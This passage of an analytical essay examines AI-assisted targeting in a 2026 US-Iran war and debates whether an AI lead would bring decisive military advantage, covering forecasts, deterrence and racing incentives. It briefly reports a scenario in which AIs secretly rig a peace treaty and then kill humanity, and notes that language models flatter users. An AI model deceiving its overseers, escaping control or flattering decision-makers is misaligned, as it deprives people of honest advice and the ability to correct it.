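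Mistakes like this can also affect the rest of a war. Schmitt recalls that after an American strike killed hundreds of civilians in a Baghdad bunker in 1991, concern about further deaths hampered attacks near the city centre until the war ended. A ranking of targets by military importance would leave out this effect.

### Targets destroyed and aims achieved

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Maven's users wanted as many valuable targets as possible, but hitting them would not necessarily win the war. The number of targets struck is a proxy for progress, as the body count was in Vietnam. It is easier to verify than the body count, since a satellite can photograph a wrecked launcher, but even an accurate count is little evidence of whether Iran's government will change its behaviour.

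| Target | What the strikes achieved | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's leadership | Killed Khamenei and many senior officials | Khamenei's son succeeded him and the government survived |
| Forces threatening the strait | Reportedly destroyed much of their equipment | Attacks on tankers continued into December |
| Nuclear programme | Trump said strikes in 2025 had "obliterated" it | In August the location of much of the enriched uranium was still unverified |
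| Iran's ability to attack its neighbours | Reduced it, according to Cooper | Iran attacked Bahrain in November |

The gap between military and strategic results was clearest in the strait. Schmitt argues that ships stay away because a threat exists, almost regardless of its size. Suppose a tanker and its cargo are worth $200 million and a voyage earns $2 million. Even if the owner ignores the danger to the crew, the voyage makes sense only if the chance of losing the ship is below 1%. If Iran can sink one ship in ten and air strikes destroy four-fifths of its weapons, the risk might fall to 2%. The owner would still keep the tanker in port, despite the impressive military result.

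Iran can also replace its mines, small boats and mobile missiles fairly quickly and cheaply. To reopen the strait by bombing alone, the United States would have to destroy nearly all of them and keep destroying their replacements. Escorting ships lowers the risk to each one without requiring the United States to find every launcher, which may explain why so much oil has apparently moved under escort.

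Schmitt also thinks the United States struck its most valuable targets too early. A threat to kill a leader is useful in bargaining only while he is alive. Killing Khamenei on the first night showed his successors that the government's survival was at stake, which gave them more reason to endure the bombing. This is plausible, though nobody can know whether Khamenei would have made a deal under threat.

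### Air campaigns without AI

Bombing often failed to produce political change before Maven existed. Arquilla cites Korea, where American bombers flattened North Korean cities but the war ended in a draw, and Vietnam, where the United States dropped more bombs on the North than had fallen on Nazi Germany. In 1999, however, 78 days of bombing helped persuade Serbia to withdraw from Kosovo. A Stimson Center analysis from the start of the Iran war concluded that air power had never toppled a government by itself.

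The air campaigns of the 1991 Gulf War and the 2026 war with Iran both lasted 38 days. In 1991 a large ground force then drove the weakened Iraqi army out of Kuwait, but no ground force followed the bombing in 2026. Schmitt argues that the United States gained a brief advantage from the opening strikes but had no operation ready to turn it into a lasting gain.

This history makes it hard to blame AI for the outcome, despite O'Connor's title. According to his article, former officials thought the systems had largely worked as designed. With slower targeting, the United States would probably have hit fewer targets and faced much the same problem in the strait.

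The history also does not rule out faster targeting deciding a war. CSIS's *Would Air Strikes Against Iran Work?* argues that air power alone has achieved impressive results when it had suitable objectives. A country trying to stop an invasion fleet, for instance, would come very close to achieving its aim by sinking ships quickly. Arquilla is also enthusiastic about AI in tactical roles, and describes a 2019 Army war game in which a small force with AI-run reconnaissance beat a much larger one. He objects to the hope that AI will make bombing an enemy's homeland decisive.

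### The administration's account

Cooper says the United States achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region. He may be right by that measure, since Iran could be weaker and still able to attack Bahrain. But according to the Stimson Center, Trump promised at the start of the war to wipe out Iran's military strength and told its security forces to surrender or "face certain death". In June, Turse (2026) judged in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump’s Failed Iran War Objectives* that none of Trump's stated goals had been met.

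By December, Trump was arguing that the United States needed neither a deal nor more bombing, because its blockade was choking Iran's economy. The navy had turned back or redirected at least 163 vessels. The blockade could still work. Schmitt notes that a blockade puts continuous pressure on an enemy, whereas an enemy can absorb individual air strikes. If Iran eventually gives way, Maven's speed in the first 38 days will be only part of the reason.

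Feldstein's explanation is hard to confirm. Cooper said in March that AI let leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced an "AI-first" strategy in January. These statements show that they valued speed, but not that they thought it would be enough. Schmitt reports that military leaders foresaw that Iran might close the strait and that political leaders rejected the idea. Some leaders during the Vietnam War also had a good warning and did not act on it.

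### The advice nobody seems to have sought

Maven's users asked it for targets, but no public evidence shows that anyone asked Maven or Claude whether the United States should go to war or how Iran would respond. The war is therefore a poor test of whether a machine could judge strategy.

Marcus argues that language models should not plan wars or predict their outcomes (*In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*). He says they lack a deep understanding of the world, cope badly with new situations and flatter their users. Flattery would be especially dangerous for a leader who already wanted to attack.

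His doubts about prediction look weaker now that models have matched the best human forecasters in tournaments. A president could therefore reasonably ask several models what Iran would do if he attacked, but he could also ignore their answers, as political leaders apparently ignored the warning about the strait.

Somebody also has to choose the aim of the war before Maven can rank targets, and that choice is the most important one. Maven could presumably take seconds to produce a list, whether the aim was to bring down Iran's government or to get an agreement on nuclear weapons. Iran's leader belongs near the top of the first list, but he may not belong on the second at all, because somebody has to have the authority to sign the agreement and make the army obey it.

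## Forecasts of an AI arms race

Faster targeting did not bring the United States a settlement with Iran. Some forecasters would reply that this is weak evidence about the future, because they expect superintelligence, AI much better than the best humans at every intellectual task. They think the first country to build it could dominate the rest.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014. According to *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, he meant an advantage large enough for "complete world domination", which is more than a country needs to impose its will on a single rival with acceptable losses. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written more modestly of "robust military superiority". Under any of these definitions, a country with better AI still has to use it to produce better weapons, more weapons, or better decisions.

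### From a lead in AI to a lead in war

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers who fit a century of military invention into less than a decade. He cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000, as an example of what a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can do. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

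Whether a lead of a few years can become a lead of a few decades depends on how much AI speeds up military research. Suppose the leader's research becomes ten times faster, and the follower's does the same two years later. In those two years, the leader makes 20 years of ordinary progress and the follower makes two. The leader is then 18 years ahead, which is close to Aschenbrenner's figure, and keeps that lead while both work at the new speed. With the same speedup, a four-month lead would put the leader only three years ahead. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of "mere months" could also be decisive, but four months would become 20 years only if research became about 60 times faster.

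The Gulf War is also a poor guide to what a 20-year lead is worth. If Biddle is right, American technology did so much damage partly because the Iraqis made basic mistakes, and a more skilful army would have suffered less.

AI 2027 is a month-by-month scenario with a similar story, published in April 2025 by another former OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, and four co-authors. A fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research, and by September 2027 its AI makes a year of ordinary progress in algorithms every week. China steals one of OpenBrain's models but has much less computing power and trails by two or three months. According to the summary of AI 2027, the leading country will "by default" gain a decisive technological and military advantage, and its rivals must then go to war, make a deal or effectively surrender.

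Neither of the scenario's two endings includes an American military victory over China. In the ending where the United States keeps racing, both countries build huge arsenals of new weapons, even though China was three months behind. In 2029 they sign a peace deal that their AIs have secretly rigged, and in 2030 the resulting AI kills everyone. In the other ending, the United States slows down to make its AI safer, and later uses its stronger position to negotiate a favourable deal with China's AI. The scenario is more a warning about losing control of AI than a description of how one country would defeat another.

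Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubt that rivals would let a leader get that far. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they predict that states would threaten to sabotage any AI project that seemed to endanger their survival. A state might secretly spoil a training run or destroy a data centre. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Their theory could hold even if an AI lead would not be decisive, as long as rivals feared that it might be.

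AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that states would struggle to see how far their rivals had progressed. A state that guessed wrong could attack a harmless project or wait too long. Fujimoto and Benz describe how arms inspectors once distinguished two outwardly identical Soviet nuclear missiles by measuring neutrons, but nobody has an instrument that can show whether a data centre contains a superintelligence.

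*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the theory against its critics. Deterrence might work even if a state doesn't know exactly what a rival's data centres contain, since the largest ones are hard to hide and the state could threaten them anyway. But satellites would not detect a breakthrough that came from a better algorithm instead of a bigger data centre.

### Which advantages the forecasts need

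A lead in AI could help a country in at least five ways, and the two forecasts that describe a decisive advantage in detail rely on them to different degrees.

| Route to advantage | Situational Awareness | AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Better strategic judgment | Not needed | Helpful, but the AI uses it mainly to win over its own side's leaders |
| Faster staff work | Not needed | Minor |
| Cyber operations | Possibly enough by itself | A serious worry for officials |
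| Weapons research | Essential | Essential |
| Industrial output | Very important | Very important |

Aschenbrenner's argument would hold even if AI never learned to judge what a war was for. A country that could find every enemy submarine and shoot down every missile could win with mediocre generals. The failures of combat models and security scores are therefore weaker evidence against his forecast than they might seem. Still, someone would have to decide whether to use such an advantage, for instance by attacking a nuclear power before it caught up, and the wrong decision could kill millions of people.

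A small improvement in planning might also bring a large, sudden advantage. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), describes military traps that a planner can avoid only by looking far enough ahead. Suppose a new supply route works well for four decisions but leaves an army stranded after the fifth. Software that looks four decisions ahead will recommend the route, while software that looks five ahead will reject it.

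Planning many moves ahead works only if the software can predict each step. Software that predicts each enemy reply correctly 80% of the time will get five in a row right only about a third of the time. Deep planning should help most with problems such as logistics, where much depends on distances and loads that a computer can calculate.

### Hacking, weapons and factories

Cyber operations are the fastest route to an advantage from AI, because a country can use new software without waiting for a factory to build anything. In the scenario AI 2027, American officials wonder whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". The best recent evidence concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence that June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*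 It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but it was unclear how much the model helped in practice with finding new ones.

A seven-month jump supports part of the forecasters' case, since it shows that a dangerous ability can arrive earlier than expected. But defenders can use the same model. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, and an exploit usually stops working once somebody fixes the flaw behind it. Even in AI 2027, American cyberattacks on China's AI project do no serious immediate damage, because China has disconnected the project from outside networks. An attacker who blinded an enemy for a week would also need forces ready to take advantage of it.

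Weapons research suits machines better than strategy does, because researchers can often measure success, for example by testing whether a new coating reflects less radar. Pruet and colleagues think deep learning can solve any problem where success can be measured, given enough data and computing power. They imagine AI making research on underwater sensors ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century of progress at the earlier pace, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had first deployed.

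Faster research does not speed up every stage of fielding a weapon. If a weapon normally takes five years to design and another ten to test, build and introduce, designing it ten times faster cuts the total from 15 years to 10.5. Software and small drones need much less time after the design stage, so a lead in AI would probably affect them long before it affected submarines.

Both forecasts therefore depend on AI transforming factories too. Aschenbrenner expects robots to build millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. In AI 2027, the robot economy would take about a year to double on its own, and less when it trades with people.

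At that speed, a short lead does not produce many more robots. If two countries start with the same output and double it every year, the one that starts three months earlier will have only 19% more, while a two-year lead would give it four times as much. If output doubled every month, a three-month lead would give an eightfold advantage. The countries may also start with different levels of output. Aschenbrenner notes that China added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. A country slightly behind in AI might therefore have more robots.

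### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

A large lead in drones and factories would not let one nuclear power dictate terms to another, because the weaker side could still threaten to destroy cities. Aschenbrenner accepts that his forecast must account for this. He expects better sensors to find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones to sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

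Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argue instead in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025) that nuclear deterrence would probably survive advances in AI, because an attacker has to succeed almost perfectly and the defender can respond to each new threat.

An attacker must be nearly certain of destroying each weapon to eliminate a large nuclear arsenal. If a country has 100 nuclear weapons and its enemy has an independent 95% chance of destroying each one, five would survive on average, and the chance that none did would be only 0.6%. The attacker would need a 99.9% chance against each weapon to have a 90% chance of destroying all 100, which would still leave a 10% risk of nuclear retaliation.

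This calculation could be misleading if the weapons shared a weakness, such as a flaw in the command system that might disable all 100 at once. Aschenbrenner mentions the possibility of remotely deactivating an enemy's weapons. But the attacker couldn't fully test such a method without revealing it, so its leaders would have to risk their own cities on a prediction that it would work.

Edward Geist argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI could improve deception as well as detection, which would help the defender hide its weapons. If software helped a country create nine convincing decoys for every real launcher, an attacker facing 100 real launchers would have to destroy 1,000 targets. The forecasters can reply that a superintelligence might see through decoys designed by a weaker AI, but the attack would still fail if the decoys hid even one launcher.

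*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) presents an unresolved debate over whether very advanced AI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly give more people the means to cause destruction. The difference matters for decisive advantage because, if many groups could build highly destructive weapons, the leading country might be stronger than any rival and still less safe than before.

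### How long a lead lasts

The AI 2027 forecasters have checked some of their predictions. In a note added to the scenario's site in November 2025, they explained that they considered 2027 the most likely year for very advanced AI when the scenario came out, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. In their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they judged that AI was progressing at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75% of that pace, AI that could replace a leading company's human programmers would arrive in mid-2027, a few months later than in the scenario.

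Their predictions about China were less accurate. In the scenario, the Chinese government merged its AI companies into one national effort by mid-2026, but the forecasters conclude in their update that this had apparently not happened. The scenario also put China's best models about six months behind. On one index that combines many tests, the gap appeared to be about four months, but the forecasters suspect the true gap was larger because China did not seem to have a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

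A gap of four to six months is short compared with the one to three years in Aschenbrenner's main argument. In 2024 he also warned that China could match American models by building more power plants and stealing algorithms. A gap of the same length could still become more valuable, because AI that speeds up research would allow more progress each month. That is why the forecasters worry about a lead of a few months, which would hardly matter today.

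Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan object to inferring power from AI capability. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. If so, a country that is four months behind in AI but adopts it a year sooner could have the better army.

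Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, made much the same point to Pruet and colleagues, comparing a military that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. War can force an army to adopt technology quickly, as Ukraine and Russia have done with drones, so peacetime habits may be a poor guide to how fast a military would adopt AI in war, but this applies to the follower as well as the leader.

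### What Chinese officers saw in AlphaGo

In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), the American analyst Elsa Kania reported that Chinese military thinkers saw AlphaGo's victories over Lee Sedol and Ke Jie as a sign that AI could handle the complex analysis and planning that war requires. Some expected AI to change warfare so much that people would struggle to keep up with the speed of machine decisions.

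Later Chinese writing is more cautious. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) reviewed dozens of Chinese-language articles and found defence experts worried about poor data, vulnerable networks, inadequate testing and systems that soldiers could not trust, obstacles that are mostly absent from Go.

The Chinese military is still interested, however. In October 2026, 中国军网 published *人工智能重塑现代战争指挥保障体系* ("AI is reshaping the command-support system of modern war"), in which two scholars at the military's National Defence University survey foreign uses of AI. They begin with the US Air Force's latest planning experiment. They also describe Marichka, a Ukrainian program that compares forces, estimates losses and drafts several plans, while commanders still decide on the aim, the timing and the use of troops.

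In their article, Li Jianping and Ji Fengzhu expect AI to take over more of the repetitive work so that commanders can concentrate on strategic assessment and the most important decisions. They warn that when algorithms assess the results of attacks, their speed also magnifies the consequences of a misjudgment. American officers have similar hopes and fears about such tools.

These articles give little support to the idea that China's military is counting on an AI strategist to win its wars. American officials who assume it is could end up racing to counter a plan that does not exist. However, published articles may not show what China's leaders believe, and these discuss present-day AI, not superintelligence.

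### When racing pays

Whether it is worthwhile for a country to race for the lead in AI can depend on whether that lead would be decisive. Suppose racing raises the country's chance of leading by 0.3, and a decisive lead is worth 100 units to it. Suppose racing also adds a 0.1 chance of a disaster, such as a war or losing control of the AI, that would mean a loss of 200 units. The expected gain of 30 units then exceeds the expected loss of 20, but it would not if the lead were less decisive and worth under about 67 units.

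The expected loss from the disaster is 0.1 × 200 = 20. If a lead proves decisive with probability *d*, the expected benefit is 0.3 × 100 × *d*, or 30*d*. Racing is therefore worthwhile only if 30*d* is greater than 20, that is, if *d* is above two-thirds. A government that thinks a lead has an even chance of being decisive should not race, because the expected benefit would be only 15.

The answer is sensitive to the numbers, all of which are invented. Each row of the table changes the original example in one way.

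| Change to the example | Racing pays if the chance that a lead is decisive exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| Racing adds a 0.05 chance of disaster | 33% |
| Racing adds a 0.15 chance of disaster | Racing never pays |
| Racing raises the chance of leading by only 0.1 | Racing never pays |
| A rival's decisive lead would cost 100, and racing makes the rival 0.3 less likely to lead | 33% |
| The same, but a rival's decisive lead would cost 300 | 17% |

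In the last row, most of the expected benefit of racing comes from making the rival's lead less likely, which contributes 90*d*, compared with 30*d* from the country's own possible lead. A government that sees defeat as catastrophic can therefore decide to race even if it thinks a lead is very unlikely to be decisive.

If the rival reasons in the same way, both will race. Their efforts cancel out, so neither is more likely to lead than before, but each has added a 0.1 chance of disaster and is 20 worse off than if neither had raced. If one country's disaster would also hurt the other, as it would if an AI escaped human control, each is about 40 worse off.

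This argument applies even if a lead would not actually be decisive. In the case where a rival's lead would bring a loss of 100, a government that puts the chance of decisiveness at 60% expects a net gain from racing of 60 × 0.6 − 20, or 16. If the real chance is 10%, racing brings a net loss of 14. But the government may never discover its mistake, because two countries that keep pace do not find out what a lead would have done. Soviet leaders had a similar problem with their threshold for an American attack.

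A threat of sabotage could make racing less attractive. If the rival's saboteurs could halve the extra chance of leading from 0.3 to 0.15, racing would never be worthwhile in the original example. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope for this benefit. But the belief that makes racing attractive also makes it tempting to carry out the sabotage.

Pruet and colleagues compare gradual and sudden arrival of AI's benefits. A country that is behind has little reason to attack if the benefits arrive gradually, because it can tolerate its losses, but it may prefer to attack first if they arrive suddenly and decisively. Persuading a rival that superintelligence would bring total dominance could therefore provoke the strike the leading country most wants to avoid.

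Aschenbrenner does not think a treaty could stop the race in its early stages, because either side could break out of it too easily. He wants the democracies to build a lead large enough to let them slow down for safety. They could delay for six months with a two-year lead, but not with a two-month one. This is a serious argument for racing even if a lead is not decisive in war. It fails, however, if trying to build a large lead makes the rival hurry too.

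Kokotajlo and his co-authors reach a different conclusion in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), analysts in the story keep telling the American government that China will gain a dangerous advantage if the United States slows down alone. The president accepts this argument and proposes joint regulation, and China agrees. In the calculation, an agreement removes the added risk for both sides without anyone having to prove that a lead would not be decisive, but it would still depend on each government being able to check what the other was doing.

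### What would settle the argument

The forecasters' best reply to the historical record is that every earlier failure involved a far weaker system. The computers used in Vietnam could average hamlet scores but could not assess whether bombing was backfiring. A superintelligence might notice that officials were counting the wrong thing, request better data and think of a strategy that nobody had considered. No past war can show how useful such a system would be, because nobody has ever had one.

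This is a good reason not to treat the failures of old models as proof that AI will fail too, but it is weaker where the obstacle was something other than a lack of intelligence. Johnson's government had good analysis of attrition and still continued the war. The enemy will also have AI, and a slightly weaker superintelligence may be good enough to hide missiles or repair a network.

The date when AI reaches a given ability will not settle the dispute either. *Situational Awareness a Two-Year Scorecard* compares Aschenbrenner's view that human-level AI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" with a forecasting community's estimate of a 25% chance by 2029. He could be right about the date and wrong about the military consequences, or the reverse. It would also mean little if some details of AI 2027 turned out wrong. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author of the scenario,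 points out that a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one but gives people something specific to examine.

Better studies would test each route separately. For cyber operations, researchers could give an attacker the newest model and a defender one that is six months older, and see whether the defender can keep a military network running. If the attacker won almost every time, even after the defender had studied earlier attacks, a short lead would look much more dangerous. For weapons research, the most useful figure would be the time from a new idea to a weapon that troops can use. If that fell from ten years to one, Aschenbrenner's argument would become much stronger. If AI produced thousands of designs that then waited years for testing and factories, Kapoor and his co-authors would have the better case.

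Strategic judgment needs a harder test than planning software does. Two staffs with different AI models could play the same kind of repeated war games, but the staff with the better model would have to keep winning after its opponents adapted, and to achieve political aims as well as destroy forces. Evaluators could then compare its forecasts of how foreign governments would react with real events.

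The most important evidence may never become public. A navy that learned to track every enemy submarine would try to keep it secret, because the enemy would look for countermeasures as soon as it found out. The enemy therefore could not tell from the lack of an announcement whether the breakthrough had happened.
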